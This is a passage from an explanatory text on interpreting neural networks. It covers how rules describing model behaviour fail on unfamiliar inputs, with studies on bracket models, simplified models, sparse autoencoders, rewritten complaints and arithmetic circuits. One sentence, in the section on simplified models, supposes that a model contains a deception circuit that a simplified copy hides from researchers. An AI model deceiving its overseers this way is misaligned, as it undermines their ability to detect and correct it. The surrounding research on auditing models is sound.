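The first approach has a precedent in research on human vision, where researchers use neural networks as competing models of how people recognise objects. *Controversial stimuli* (2019) proposes gradually altering an image until two networks classify it differently, then asking people what they see. The test doesn't require a correct label, because any answer counts against at least one of the networks. Similarly, if two rules predict different outputs from a model on the same input, at least one of them must be wrong about that input, whatever the model does.

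*Distinguishing representational geometries with controversial stimuli* (2022) compared six models of how people judge the similarity of faces. On ordinary faces, all six predicted people's judgements nearly as well as the noise in those judgements allowed, and the differences between them were mostly insignificant. On faces chosen to make the models disagree, one model was clearly better than the other five. Because these faces are deliberately unusual, the paper uses scores on them to compare models, not to measure how good any of them is.

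Testing on unfamiliar inputs can also show that neither of two competing hypotheses is fully correct. In *Decomposing Prediction Mechanisms for In-Context Recall* (2025), a model had to resume one of several number sequences after seeing the symbol that labelled it. The model might have used the label, or ignored it and worked out the sequence from the numbers. The researchers tested these hypotheses with unfamiliar prompts, such as ones with a misleading label. They found that the model used the label for its first prediction and a poorer version of the second method after that.

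### One bracket string under two rules

The bracket-sorting models of Li and colleagues are a good test case because the researchers knew the rival rules, counting and nesting, in advance. In a properly nested string, the closing brackets never outnumber the opening ones at any point, reading from the left. The string "))((())(" separates the two rules:

| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
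|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bracket | ) | ) | ( | ( | ( | ) | ) | ( |
| Opening minus closing so far | −1 | −2 | −1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | −1 | 0 |

The counting rule depends only on the last figure, which is 0, so it accepts the string. The nesting rule rejects it because the figure is below 0 at positions 1, 2, 3 and 7.

Li and colleagues trained the models on 200,000 different strings of up to 40 brackets. Half satisfied both rules and half satisfied neither. The 270 models had one, two or three layers and two or four attention heads per layer. They also differed in their random starting weights, the order of the training data, and the amount of *weight decay*, a setting that steadily shrinks weights during training. The researchers tested the models on 1,000 strings that, like the one above, have equal numbers of opening and closing brackets but are not properly nested.

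The table counts the models that came close to a simple rule on these strings. There were 90 models of each depth.

| Layers | Counting rule, every string | First-symbol rule | Nesting rule, at least 90% of strings |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 61 | 18 | 0 |
| Two | 0 | 0 | 15 |
| Three | 5 | 0 | 13 |

The first-symbol rule accepts any string that starts with an opening bracket and rejects the rest. The 18 models in that group can't have used it on familiar strings. It would have accepted every good string but rejected only about half of the bad ones, for an accuracy of about 75%, whereas all the models were at least 99% accurate on those strings. They used this cruder rule only on unfamiliar strings, so no test on familiar strings could have revealed it.

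Li and colleagues suspect that the first-symbol rule is left over from early in training, and that these models learned to suppress it only on strings like those they were trained on. Two observations support this. Many one-layer models that ended up counting seem to have followed the first-symbol rule earlier in training. Also, all 18 first-symbol models were trained without weight decay, which tends to remove parts of a model that go unused, while every one-layer model trained with weight decay learned to count.

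The choice of test strings matters here too. Both the first-symbol rule and the nesting rule reject the string in the table, so it can't show which rule a model follows. The string "())(" can, because only the first-symbol rule accepts it. About 55% of the test strings began with a closing bracket, so a first-symbol model agreed with the nesting rule about 55% of the time. Without looking at individual strings, an investigator could have mistaken this for random guessing.

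Li and colleagues conclude that models follow one rule or another and don't fall on a continuum. That fits the one-layer models well but the deeper ones less well. Only three of the 270 models followed the nesting rule on every test string, and more than 70 of the 90 two-layer models agreed with it on between 20% and 90% of strings, so "follows the nesting rule" is at best a rough description of those models.

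### Predicting the rule from attention patterns

Li and colleagues then tried to predict which rule a model would use on unfamiliar strings, using only its attention on familiar ones. The models classify a string at a marker after the last bracket. In some models, an attention head at this marker separates positions where closing brackets outnumber opening ones so far from all other positions, by giving one group more attention. They looked for heads that did this on at least 80% of the strings that had both kinds of position. Since the counting rule doesn't need this information, they expected models with such a head to follow the nesting rule.

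Among the two- and three-layer models, 96% of those with such a head rejected more than half of the badly nested strings. But 32% of the models that rejected more than half had no such head, so checking for the head would miss them.

The researchers fitted predictors on some models and tested them on others. Each score below is the probability that a predictor ranks a randomly chosen nesting model above a randomly chosen non-nesting model, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

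| Information used | New models, familiar training settings | New models, unfamiliar training settings |
|---|---|---|
| Whether the model has such a head | 0.85 | 0.73 |
| Five general attention statistics | 0.88 | 0.75 |
| Depth, number of heads and weight decay | 0.95 | 0.54 |

When the fitting data included models trained with the same settings, those settings predicted a model's behaviour better than its attention did. Attention was the better predictor only when the fitting data had no models with the same combination of depth and weight decay. That case is more realistic, since a new model is rarely trained in exactly the same way as an old one. But even then the predictor must be fitted to a population of similar models whose behaviour is already known, which may not exist for a large commercial model.

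Li and colleagues repeated the study with 79 language models that turn English statements into questions. In the training examples, moving the first auxiliary verb to the front gave the same result as moving the main one. The two rules give different results for "My dog who doesn't sing does dance". Moving the main auxiliary gives "Does my dog who doesn't sing dance?", and moving the first gives "Doesn't my dog who sing does dance?" Of the 59 models with a head that attended to the main auxiliary in familiar sentences, 76% favoured the correct rule on sentences like this one. However, the reported figures imply that about 67% of all 79 models did too, so having such a head is a fairly weak guide to which rule a model favours.

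### Patterns that predict a rule but work against it

An attention pattern that predicts which rule a model follows need not help the model follow it. The bracket models mainly had two types of head. *Violation-detecting heads* always attend more to positions where closing brackets outnumber opening ones so far. *Sign-matching heads* do so only if closing brackets also outnumber opening ones in the whole string, and otherwise attend more to the other positions. Li and colleagues ablated the attention patterns by making every head spread its attention evenly over the preceding tokens. Models with violation-detecting heads then followed the nesting rule less often, as expected, but models with sign-matching heads followed it more often, so their attention patterns must have been suppressing the rule.

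This could happen because the test strings all contain equal numbers of opening and closing brackets. On such strings, a sign-matching head attends to the positions that satisfy the nesting rule. In "))((())(", it attends mostly to positions 4, 5, 6 and 8 and little to the other four, which are the reason to reject the string. Spreading attention evenly gives those four more weight. But a head can produce the sign-matching pattern only if the model has computed which type of bracket is more numerous up to each position. The pattern is therefore a sign that the model keeps a running balance, even if this head uses it badly. Li and colleagues suggest that sign-matching heads are either a side effect of learning the nesting rule or a mechanism that malfunctions on unfamiliar strings.

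The reversal, however, appeared when the researchers classified heads by their behaviour on the unfamiliar strings. When they classified heads by their behaviour on familiar strings, as they did for the predictions, ablating either type tended to weaken the nesting rule. One reason may be that a quarter of the heads that were sign-matching on familiar strings detected violations on the unfamiliar ones. In the question-forming models, ablating the predictive heads changed the results by less than one percentage point, so the pattern neither supported nor suppressed the rule in those models.

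These results matter because researchers often treat ablation as the standard test of an explanation. Spreading attention evenly lowered accuracy on familiar strings by only 0.6 percentage points on average, and its effects on familiar and unfamiliar strings were weakly correlated (0.24). Someone who ran the ablation only on familiar strings would conclude that attention patterns hardly matter. An ablation with no effect is weak evidence against a mechanism, since the model may have a substitute that works only on familiar inputs.

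A reliable indicator is enough to forecast a model's behaviour, even if it has no causal role, but changing the behaviour requires causal evidence. For example, an engineer who removed the sign-matching heads to weaken the nesting rule would probably strengthen it.

Causal evidence can also improve forecasts of whether a model will answer correctly. Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025), in *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*, tried to predict which of Llama 3 8B's answers would be correct after a change to the prompt that shouldn't matter. Their best method requires a known mechanism. It takes the activity that represents an intermediate result on the new prompt, inserts it into prompts the model answers correctly, and checks whether the output changes as the mechanism implies. If it does, the model's answer to the new prompt is probably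 correct.

One task was to judge whether an item's price lay between two bounds. On ordinary prompts, a simple classifier trained on the activity at the last token was better than the causal method at predicting whether the model's answer was correct. The classifier scored 0.955 and the causal method 0.907, on the same scale as in the table above. When the researchers replaced the dollar sign with a lira sign, the classifier's score fell to 0.627 and the causal method's only to 0.856. The causal method did best in eight of ten such tests, which included misspellings, paraphrases and changes of language.

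The two studies don't conflict. Huang and colleagues predicted whether individual answers from one model would be correct, using mechanisms that other researchers had already established. Li and colleagues predicted which rule each of many models would follow, without a known mechanism. A causal role doesn't guarantee a good forecast either. Huang and colleagues found that some activity in early layers had strong causal effects but predicted correctness poorly, probably because the model computes it easily whether or not the final answer is right. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) still lists detecting generalisation failures as a significant challenge for interpretability.

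### Simplified models on new structures

Researchers sometimes get the rule from a simplified copy of the model. They remove detail until they can understand what remains, check that the copy still gives the same outputs, and then describe the copy. *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models* (Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues, 2024) showed that this check can mislead if it uses only familiar inputs.

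Two-layer transformers were trained to predict closing brackets in strings with 20 types of bracket, nested up to ten levels deep. To predict a closing bracket, the model had to find the most recent opening bracket that was still unmatched. The attention head in the second layer did this by comparing how deeply the brackets were nested. The trained models were perfect on familiar arrangements of opening and closing brackets, nearly perfect on new arrangements, and about 75% accurate on nesting deeper than in training.

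The head scores tokens by comparing lists of 32 numbers. Friedman and colleagues used singular value decomposition, which finds the directions in which the lists vary most, and kept only the strongest few. With four directions, the simplified model matched the original's predictions on nearly 100% of familiar arrangements. On new arrangements it often disagreed with the original, which was still nearly perfect. Someone who studied the simplified model would have underestimated how well the original generalises.

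A different simplification, *one-hot attention*, had the opposite effect. It gives all of the head's attention to the highest-scoring token instead of spreading some over the others. The simplified model matched the original closely on familiar and new arrangements, and was slightly more accurate on strings nested more deeply than those in training. In many of these cases the original gave the right bracket the most attention but also gave some to others, which caused errors that the simplified model avoided. A rule such as "it matches each closing bracket to the last open one" would therefore have overstated the original's accuracy on deeper strings. The rule would still have passed a test on new arrangements, so success on one kind of unfamiliar input doesn't guarantee success on another.

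The errors suggest why the four-direction version failed. One of the strongest directions indicated whether the nesting depth was odd or even. This helps to match brackets, since matching brackets have the same depth, but it can't distinguish a depth of 3 from a depth of 5. On new arrangements, the simplified head tended to choose a position an even number of places from the right one. The finer distinctions were in weaker directions, which account for little of the variation on familiar strings but matter a great deal on new ones. Fitting the simplification to more varied strings might help, but Friedman and colleagues point out that it could still leave out an important feature if that feature is weak.

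They found a similar gap in larger transformers trained to predict the next character in Java functions. They simplified one attention head at a time and measured the simplified model's agreement with the original on characters the original had predicted correctly. Agreement was consistently higher on new Java functions than on JavaScript, PHP and Go. More deeply nested Java showed no gap, perhaps because real code contains other clues to which bracket comes next.

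The gap was also smaller for spaces and standard keywords, which can usually be predicted from nearby text, than for closing brackets and names that had occurred earlier in the function. Simplifying one head lowered agreement on repeated names to 75% in Java and to as little as 61% in the other languages. This head appears to find an earlier occurrence of the current text and copy what followed it, which requires precise use of context. Simplified models may therefore be least reliable for the behaviour that is hardest to state as a short rule.

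Friedman and colleagues also tested models on translating simple instructions into commands, and found no gap for a new verb and a small one for longer commands. All these models were small. Simplifying a whole circuit at once might have produced larger gaps, but they never did this.

### The same problem in sparse autoencoders

Later work extends this finding to the tools that researchers now use on language models. Lim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Geometry-Adaptive Explainer for Faithful Dictionary-Based Interpretability under Distribution Shift*, studied sparse autoencoders and transcoders, which are similar but imitate the output of a feed-forward layer. Both learn a dictionary of directions from familiar text. On a different kind of text, the model's activity may lie mostly along other directions, which the dictionary covers poorly. If Δ is the distance between the main directions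 in the dictionary and those the model uses on the new text, then

aΔ² ≤ avoidable error ≤ bΔ²

The avoidable error is the activity lost by using the dictionary's main directions instead of the best set of the same size. The constants a and b depend on the model's activity on the new text.

Lim and colleagues also propose a repair, which rotates the dictionary towards the new directions and then refits it. The repair needs about 2,000 samples of the model's activity on the new text and took less than three seconds for the two smaller models they tested. They measured faithfulness by how far the model's score for its answer fell when they removed the 32 most important features. After the repair, this measure rose from 0.74 to 0.96 for a GPT-2 small transcoder on prompts designed to provoke false statements, but only from 0.789 to 0.794 for a sparse autoencoder on Llama 3.1 8B.

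The direction of the dictionary is only part of the problem. For the GPT-2 transcoder, rotation without refitting reduced Δ to zero but lowered faithfulness to 0.44. The full repair leaves each feature active on the same inputs as before but changes its direction, which may change its effect on the output. It also requires samples of the new text, so it can't protect against a change that nobody has noticed.

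A simplified copy of a model may compute the same outputs as the original in a different way. *Understanding AI from the Inside* calls this general difficulty the *proxy fidelity problem*. For example, researchers could search the copy for circuits that produce deception and find none, even though the original contains one.

### Rewriting complaints in 36 styles

A rule about decisions usually refers to facts, as in "It offers a refund if the bank made an error that cost the customer money." A model that follows this rule should make the same decision however the customer writes. *Same Facts, Different Remedy* (Priest, 2026) tested this using a public database of complaints to US banks and other financial companies.

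GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5-mini each rewrote every complaint in 36 styles, one for each combination of two age groups, three kinds of area, two levels of education and three levels of social status. Both were instructed to keep every fact, amount, date, name, allegation and request, and to change only the vocabulary, sentence structure and tone. Each model then judged whether the complaints it had rewritten called for no action, a correction without payment, or money. Jev, the commercial model that chooses among fixed answers, judged both sets. The definitions of the three remedies stayed the same throughout.

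The main results come from 1,000 complaints that Priest held out. The table shows how often two versions of the same complaint got different decisions about money.

| System | Versions that got money | Pairs of versions with different decisions | Complaints with any disagreement among the 36 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 8.6% | 3.8% | 14.6% |
| GPT-5-mini | 11.4% | 6.3% | 22.9% |
| Jev | set to match the system above | 2.6% to 3.3% | 10.0% to 12.6% |

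Most complaints get no money in any style, which helps keep the disagreement rate down to 3.8%. When GPT-4o-mini gave money for one version of a complaint, there was about a 22% chance that it gave none for a second version. For GPT-5-mini the chance was about 28%.

This limits the accuracy of any rule that refers only to the facts, since such a rule must give all 36 versions the same decision. If 30 versions get no money and 6 do, even the best such rule is wrong about 6 of them. In general, the lowest possible error rate is between half the rate at which pairs of versions disagree and the full rate. For GPT-4o-mini, this is between 1.9% and 3.8%, so the best possible fidelity is between 96.2% and 98.1%. The rule "it never gives money" has a fidelity of 91.4%, and the best rule about the facts would close only 56% to 78% of the gap between that and 100%.

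Adding the writer's style to the rule would hardly help. Complaints in older, better-educated and higher-status styles got slightly better remedies, but the differences in how often they got money were all under half a percentage point. Consistent effects of style accounted for only about 1.6% of the variation in Jev's estimated probability of a payment between versions of a complaint. About 47% depended on which model had written the version and about 39% mostly on the wording of the particular rewrite, and a short rule about kinds of writer would capture neither. The remaining 12% came from the order of the answer options and from random variation.

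Some of the disagreement occurs even when the wording stays the same. When Priest gave GPT-4o-mini identical texts two days later, 2.8% of its decisions changed. A study of rewrites therefore needs a baseline that repeats the same text. *Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?* (2026) used one for medical decisions. Paraphrases changed fewer than 9% of decisions on average, not significantly different from the 3% that changed when the researchers repeated the same text. Reversing the values expressed in a case changed far more decisions.

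A system that ignored the text would also be perfectly stable, so Priest checked that the three systems responded to facts. Adding a documented bank error with a specific loss made remedies more generous, and making the problem the customer's own fault made them less so. The difference between the effects of these two edits was 49 to 387 times the largest difference between groups of styles, depending on the system.

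### Auditing whether the facts stayed the same

A model told to preserve facts may still change them. If a rewrite turns "the bank charged me twice" into "I think the bank charged me twice", a different decision may be reasonable. Priest had two other models, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-5.2, compare originals with rewrites without seeing the decisions. They listed every difference in amounts, dates, responsibility, certainty, requests and events, and judged whether any of them could reasonably change the remedy. The sample was all 36 versions of 40 complaints, written by GPT-4o-mini. To check the two models, Priest included edits that deliberately changed the facts, and they caught 99% and 98% of them.

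They were much less consistent on the ordinary rewrites. Claude Opus 5.5 found an important change in 3.3% of them and GPT-5.2 in 11.7%, but both found one in only 1.8%. Their agreement was only slightly better than chance, with a kappa of 0.16 (0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). Catching a planted error is evidently much easier than deciding whether a slight change of emphasis matters. No human reviewers settled the disputed cases.

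The instability remained when Priest excluded every rewrite that either auditor had flagged or in which a dollar amount had changed. The rate of disagreement in this sample fell only from 5.0% to 4.7% for GPT-4o-mini and from 3.3% to 3.0% for Jev. Factual errors that the auditors noticed therefore explain little of the instability, although the estimate for Jev is too imprecise to rule out a substantial contribution. Any error that both auditors missed would still count as a change of style.

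## Handling behaviour that needs many narrow rules

Almost every rule mispredicts its model's behaviour on some inputs. An investigator can write an exception for each error, but this makes sense only if the errors are special cases. Errors have three other common causes, and each needs a different response.

| Cause | How it shows | Check |
|---|---|---|
| Random variation | The model's output changes when the input stays the same | Repeat the queries |
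| Missing variable | The disagreements share a property that the rule doesn't mention | Inspect the disagreements next to similar inputs on which the rule works |
| Mixture of rules | The rule works on one group of inputs, and a different short rule works on another | Split the data and fit a rule to each part |
| Long tail of special cases | The disagreements have little in common, and each new rule fixes only a few | Plot fidelity against the number of rules |

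Suppose ten rules for a moderation model agree with it on all but 140 of 2,000 held-out messages. The first step is to repeat the queries, because any inconsistency in the model's answers limits how closely a rule can match them. If two runs on the same messages differ on 40, or 2%, even the best possible rule has an error rate between 1% and 2%, by the same reasoning as for Priest's rewritten complaints. Random variation then explains only 20 to 40 of the 140 disagreements.

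The other causes overlap. A mixture of rules is, strictly speaking, a kind of missing variable, since the group an input belongs to is itself a variable. The distinction is still useful because accounting for a missing variable may take only one more condition, while a mixture needs a separate rule for each group.

### A missing variable in addition errors

Errors can look random until someone measures the right variable. In *The Shape of Addition*, Wen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) had Qwen3-4B add three ten-digit numbers. In one test, the model got 86% of the digits right, and most of its mistakes were off by one.

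The model writes the answer from left to right, so it has to work out the carry into each column before it has written the columns further right. Wen and colleagues define a *carry potential* for each column:

Φ = r₁/10 + r₂/100 + r₃/1000 + …

Here r₁ is the total of the digits in the next column to the right, r₂ is the total in the column after that, and so on. The correct carry is Φ rounded down. In 123 + 392 + 136, the tens add up to 14 and the units to 11, so Φ for the hundreds column is 1.4 + 0.11 = 1.51 and the carry is 1. In 163 + 372 + 163, the tens add up to 19 and the units to 8. The carry is again 1, but Φ is 1.98, so slightly overestimating Φ would give a carry of 2.

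If the model estimates Φ with a normally distributed error of standard deviation σ, the probability of a wrong carry is

P(error) = Q(δ/σ) + Q((1 − δ)/σ)

where δ is the part of Φ after the decimal point and Q(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable exceeds z. With σ at about 0.05, this curve fitted the observed error rates well (R² = 0.80). It gives an error probability of practically zero for Φ = 1.51 and about 34% for Φ = 1.98. Repeating the queries might not reveal any of this, because a model with fixed weights can make the same slip on the same sum every time.

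Two further results support the explanation. Pushing the model's activity in the direction that represents a higher or lower carry changed the digit it wrote, and borderline cases needed a smaller push. Wen and colleagues also corrected digits using the column total and carry decoded from the model's activity, which gave 86.7% accuracy. Substituting the true carry raised accuracy to 96.0%, while substituting the true column total raised it only to 90.5%, so the carry is the main source of error.

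Adding Φ to the rule "it writes the correct digit" would not raise the rule's fidelity. The formula never gives an error more than a 50% chance, so the correct digit is always the best guess. But a user can use Φ to judge when to trust the rule. If Φ is more than 0.1 from a whole number, the formula gives at most a 2.3% chance of error.

### Force laws that change from sample to sample

To test for a mixture, an investigator can split the inputs by a visible property, such as language, or by the internal mechanism the model seems to use, and compare the results with those from a random split. A study of planetary orbits shows why the random split matters.

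Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, trained a transformer with 109 million parameters on 10 million simulated sequences of planetary positions. On new solar systems it predicted the planets' positions almost perfectly, with an R² above 0.9999. The researchers wanted to know whether it had also learned Newtonian mechanics, in which the masses, relative positions and relative velocities determine what happens next. They call these quantities the state, and they tested for it with an *inductive bias probe*:

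1. Choose a simple function of the state and use it to label one point from each of 100 orbits. Repeat this with other functions to make 100 small data sets.
2. Fine-tune a separate copy of the model on each data set.
3. Have every copy predict labels for the same new inputs.
4. Take pairs of these inputs and compare how similar the copies' predictions are with how similar an oracle's are. The oracle is a simple predictor that receives the true state.

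A model can extrapolate from a hundred examples in many ways, so its predictions show which inputs it treats as alike. The orbit model often made similar predictions for very different states, and its predictions often differed between states that were very similar.

The researchers also ran the probe on models trained on the board game Othello, where the state is the position on the board. The transformer's preferred moves were legal 99.9% of the time. On the probe's scale, where 0 is uninformative and 1 is perfect, the transformer scored 0.703 for treating identical boards alike and 0.624 for telling different boards apart. An untrained transformer scored 0.708 and 0.843. The trained transformer was worse at telling boards apart when they allowed the same next moves (0.458) than when they didn't (0.625), so it may group boards by their legal moves. The probe seems to miss some of what the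 trained transformer had learned. When the researchers fine-tuned both transformers to predict which player had more pieces, the trained one was right 95.6% of the time and the untrained one 75.4%.

For the orbits, Vafa and colleagues then fine-tuned the model to predict the strength of the gravitational force. They used symbolic regression, an automatic search for a formula, to reproduce its predictions from the two masses, m₁ and m₂, and the distance r. The true law is F ∝ m₁m₂/r². Five samples of the predictions gave five different formulas, including

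F ∝ cos(cos(2.19m₁)) and F ∝ sin(r + 8569.2 + 1/m₁)

When the predictions came from an oracle, the search found the true law all five times. Vafa and colleagues conclude that the model extrapolates as if it constructs a different law for each sample.

The experiment doesn't establish that the model uses different laws in different situations. The paper calls the samples galaxies, but its appendix describes them as five random draws of 1,000 points from the same test set. If the model used one law for heavy stars and another for light ones, every draw would contain about the same mixture, and the search should give similar results. More likely, no short formula fitted well, so small differences between the samples determined which poor formula came out best. Two of the five formulas have the form cos(cos(…)), which always lies between 0.54 and 1, whereas the simulated planets' distances from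 their stars vary enough to change the true force by a factor of more than 10,000.

The result is still good evidence that the model's force predictions don't follow Newton's law, or probably any other short formula that the search allowed. The cause could be a missing variable, a long tail or large errors. To show that the law depends on the kind of solar system, someone would have to split the data by a property such as the star's mass and repeatedly find the same formula within each part. It is also unclear why the model failed to learn about force, which is the central question of *From Kepler to Newton* (2026).

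### Addition by many narrow patterns

Arithmetic is the best-studied candidate for behaviour that needs many narrow rules. *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues, 2024) examined how four language models answer prompts such as "226 − 68 =" in a single token. Its main results are for Llama 3 8B, which got 97% of additions right when both numbers were between 0 and 300.

Swapping activity between problems, one component at a time, revealed a circuit with an average faithfulness of 0.96 across the four basic arithmetic operations. The answer forms in the feed-forward layers in the second half of the model. For each operation, 200 neurons in each of these layers, about 1.5% of the layer's neurons, were enough for high faithfulness, for a total of 3,200.

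Many of these neurons respond to a pattern that a person can recognise, which Nikankin and colleagues call a heuristic. For example, one neuron is active on subtractions whose result is between 150 and 180. Others respond to remainders, certain digits or two equal numbers. To test whether a neuron matched a heuristic, a program listed all the problems that fit the heuristic, then the same number of problems that activated the neuron most. It counted a match if the two lists shared at least 60% of their problems. For neurons that directly promote particular answers, the program ranked problems by both activation and how strongly the neuron promoted the correct answer. By this test, 91% of the neurons matched at least one heuristic.

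The 60% threshold is strict for some heuristics and lenient for others. Few problems have a result between 150 and 180, so an unrelated neuron would rarely reach 60% on that heuristic. But half of all problems have an even first number, so an unrelated neuron would score about 50% on that one. The 91% therefore includes some weak matches.

Narrow patterns can combine into an exact answer. As a simplified example, suppose a model is adding 47 + 38. One group of neurons adds a point to every possible answer in the eighties, and another adds a point to every possible answer that ends in 5, so only 85 gets both points.

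| Possible answer | In the eighties | Ends in 5 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 84 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 85 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 86 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 95 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

Only 85 gets both points. Neither group has to do the whole addition, because one uses only the 7 and the 8 to find the last digit and the other only roughly estimates the size of the sum. Any range of ten consecutive numbers that includes 85, such as 78 to 87, would work equally well, because only one number in it ends in 5.

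Ablation supports this account. When Nikankin and colleagues disabled all the neurons for one heuristic, accuracy on the problems that fit it fell by an average of 29 percentage points from about 95%, more than it fell on other problems. Accuracy didn't fall to zero, partly because other heuristics still favoured the right answer. In Pythia-6.9B, disabling 25 neurons per layer from several of the heuristics that applied to a given problem reduced accuracy to nearly zero. Disabling the same number of other heuristic neurons reduced it far less.

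Llama 3 8B uses thousands of neurons to do addition, but the rule "it gives the correct sum" predicts 97% of its answers in this range. A simple rule can describe behaviour even when the mechanism behind it is complicated. A list of heuristics would be most useful for predicting the other 3%, but it doesn't help much there yet. In a comparison of 50 right and 50 wrong answers, the problems the model got wrong had more matching neurons on average, and the combined effect of those neurons in favour of the correct answer was only slightly weaker than on the problems it got right.

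### Arithmetic in later studies

Later studies found more order than a bag of unrelated heuristics would suggest. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025), as described in *Modular Arithmetic* (Baeumel, Gurgurov and colleagues, 2025), found that Claude 3.5 Haiku has one pathway for the rough size of a sum and another for its last digit. *Modular Arithmetic* reports separate groups of neurons for units, tens and hundreds in models from the Llama 3, OLMo 2 and Gemma 2 families. In its example, replacing the units group's activity during 347 + 231 with its activity from 261 + 512 changes the answer from 578 to 573. In Llama 3 8B, such swaps produced exactly the intended answer for 51% of additions when they targeted the units, 33% for the tens and 68.5% for the hundreds. These tests left out sums with a carry, which are the hardest for a digit-by-digit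 rule.

Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026), in *Arithmetic in the Wild*, found an even more compact description of one layer of Llama 3.1 8B. In that layer, 28 neurons respond to the sum in cycles of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 or 100. A neuron with a cycle of 10, for example, responds the same way to 75, 85 and 95. Disabling the 28 neurons reduced accuracy on addition from 95% to 24%, while disabling every other feed-forward neuron in the layer reduced it only to 86%, with most of the additional mistakes involving two large numbers. The model uses the same 28 neurons for questions about dates and times. To find the month six months after August, it computes 6 + 8 = 14 and then converts 14 to February.

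The number of rules depends partly on how a researcher describes the mechanism. A long list of rules about ranges and final digits may be a few cycles seen one neuron at a time. But six cycles in one layer don't fully explain the model, and exact and approximate methods may coexist. *Language Models Compare Quantities Using Number-specific and Unit-specific Heuristics* (2026) makes this point about comparing quantities, where combined heuristics gave the best description.

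A change of format doesn't seem to require a new list of rules. Naganna, Sijan and Kalita (2026), in *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?*, found that three Llama models use many of the same neurons for arithmetic written as symbols, word problems and Python code. They took problems that a model got right in one format and wrong in another, and copied the shared neurons' activity from the successful run into the failed one. In Llama 3 8B, this corrected over 97% of the failed additions and subtractions. Naganna and colleagues conclude that the failures come from different activity in a shared circuit. But these neurons help produce the answer, so the copied activity may have carried the answer with it, and the original fault could be earlier in the model.

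Training also affects which mechanism a model learns. *Convergent Evolution* (2026) reports that cyclic number features are universal in language models, but that models trained only on addition can learn different strategies when each number is a single token. *Separators Make Carry Propagation Learnable* (2026) describes a small multiplication model that learned to represent the carry explicitly when its training data had a suitable format. But a good representation of numbers isn't enough for a general rule. In *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization Using a Kripkean Challenge* (2026), improving a model's representation of numbers did not stop its accuracy from collapsing on longer ones. A rule such as "it gives the correct sum" should therefore include the range of numbers for which it holds.

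### Deciding when to stop adding rules

With a long tail, more rules nearly always help a little, so the investigator has to decide when to stop. Suppose longer lists for the moderation model give these results:

| Number of rules | Fidelity on fitting data | Fidelity on held-out data | Wrong predictions per 10,000 messages | Mistakes avoided per added rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 86.0% | 86.0% | 1,400 | |
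| 10 | 93.5% | 93.0% | 700 | 78 |
| 100 | 97.0% | 95.5% | 450 | 2.8 |
| 1,000 | 99.6% | 96.0% | 400 | 0.06 |

The repeated queries put the ceiling between 98% and 99%. The longest list exceeds this on the fitting data, so it must be fitting some random outputs. On held-out data it beats the list of 100 by half a percentage point, or ten messages out of 2,000. If it corrected 40 of the shorter list's errors and introduced 30 new ones, a difference of ten could easily be chance.

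The decision also depends on whether the rules save more time than they take to write and check. Suppose each rule takes 30 minutes, each wrong prediction wastes five minutes, and people use the rules for 10,000 messages a month. Going from one rule to ten takes four and a half hours and saves about 58 hours a month. The next 90 rules take 45 hours and save about 21 hours a month, so the company recovers the time in just over two months. The last 900 take 450 hours and save about four hours a month, so recovering the time would take about nine years, and the company will probably have replaced the model by then. It should stop at ten rules for a short audit and at about 100 for regular use.

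In the table, held-out fidelity is levelling off at 96%, at least two points below the ceiling. Either the remaining cases are too rare to learn from the fitting data, or the rules lack a variable. Reading the remaining disagreements is therefore a better use of time than writing more rules of the same kind. Writing more of them would make sense if fidelity were still rising steadily, as it was for J-Miner's sarcasm scorecards at 64 variables.

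### Reporting a rule that has exceptions

The simplest report gives a short list of rules and their overall accuracy, such as "These ten rules match the model on 93% of messages." This is good enough for estimating how many messages the model will block next month. It is less useful to someone whose message has just been blocked, because the overall accuracy doesn't show whether the rules are reliable for that message.

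Stating the range of inputs that the rules cover gives some of that information. Suppose 1,400 of the 2,000 held-out messages are in English and under 200 words long, and the rules match the model on 1,379 of these, or 98.5%, but on only 481 of the other 600, or 80%. If the model lets 80% of those 600 messages through, the rules do no better on them than always guessing "allow". The report should give the 98.5% figure for short English messages and say that the rules don't cover other messages. Users must be able to tell whether an input is in the range before they see the model's output, so "messages that are easy for the model" wouldn't work as a range. The investigator should also choose the range on one set of messages and measure fidelity on another, since choosing a range to exclude known failures inflates the fidelity measured on the same messages.

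The third option is to keep the ten rules and list 90 exceptions, which raises fidelity to 95.5% in this example. The main rules stay readable, and users can search the list for their own case. But the exceptions are hard to verify because together they correct the predictions for only 50 of the 2,000 held-out messages, or about half a message each. The overall fidelity figure is therefore almost no evidence about any particular exception. To check one, the investigator has to test the model on new messages that meet the exception's conditions and on near misses that don't. At 20 messages per exception, 90 exceptions take 1,800 queries, which is practical, but 990 would take 19,800, which is much less so. If there isn't time to test them all, the investigator should test the exceptions where a wrong prediction would do the most harm and leave the untested ones out of the list.

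## Whether failing to find a rule means there is none

A model that gives a fixed answer to each of a finite number of inputs always follows some rule, because a list of every input with its answer is a rule with perfect fidelity. Such a list is useless in practice, since writing it means running the model on every input. An investigator who keeps finding exceptions may therefore doubt that there is a rule short enough for a person to use, but can't conclude that there is no rule.

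Marcello Guarini, a philosopher who trains small neural networks to judge moral cases, calls a standard of this kind *surveyable*. *Particularism, Analogy, and Moral Cognition* defines a surveyable standard as "one with restricted length and complexity". Guarini later added a practical test: whether a person could use the standard as a premise when reasoning about what to do.

One of Guarini's networks judges cases built from two people (either of whom can be the one who acts), two actions, six motives and eight consequences. If a case can include any selection of motives and consequences, the number of possible cases is

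2 × 2 × 2⁶ × 2⁸ = 65,536

A complete list of answers would have 65,536 lines. The network produces the same answers from roughly 800 weights, which are a much shorter and equally exact rule, but nobody could reason with either the list or the weights. A rule that a person could take in as a whole would have to fit on about a page.

### When a reason changes sides

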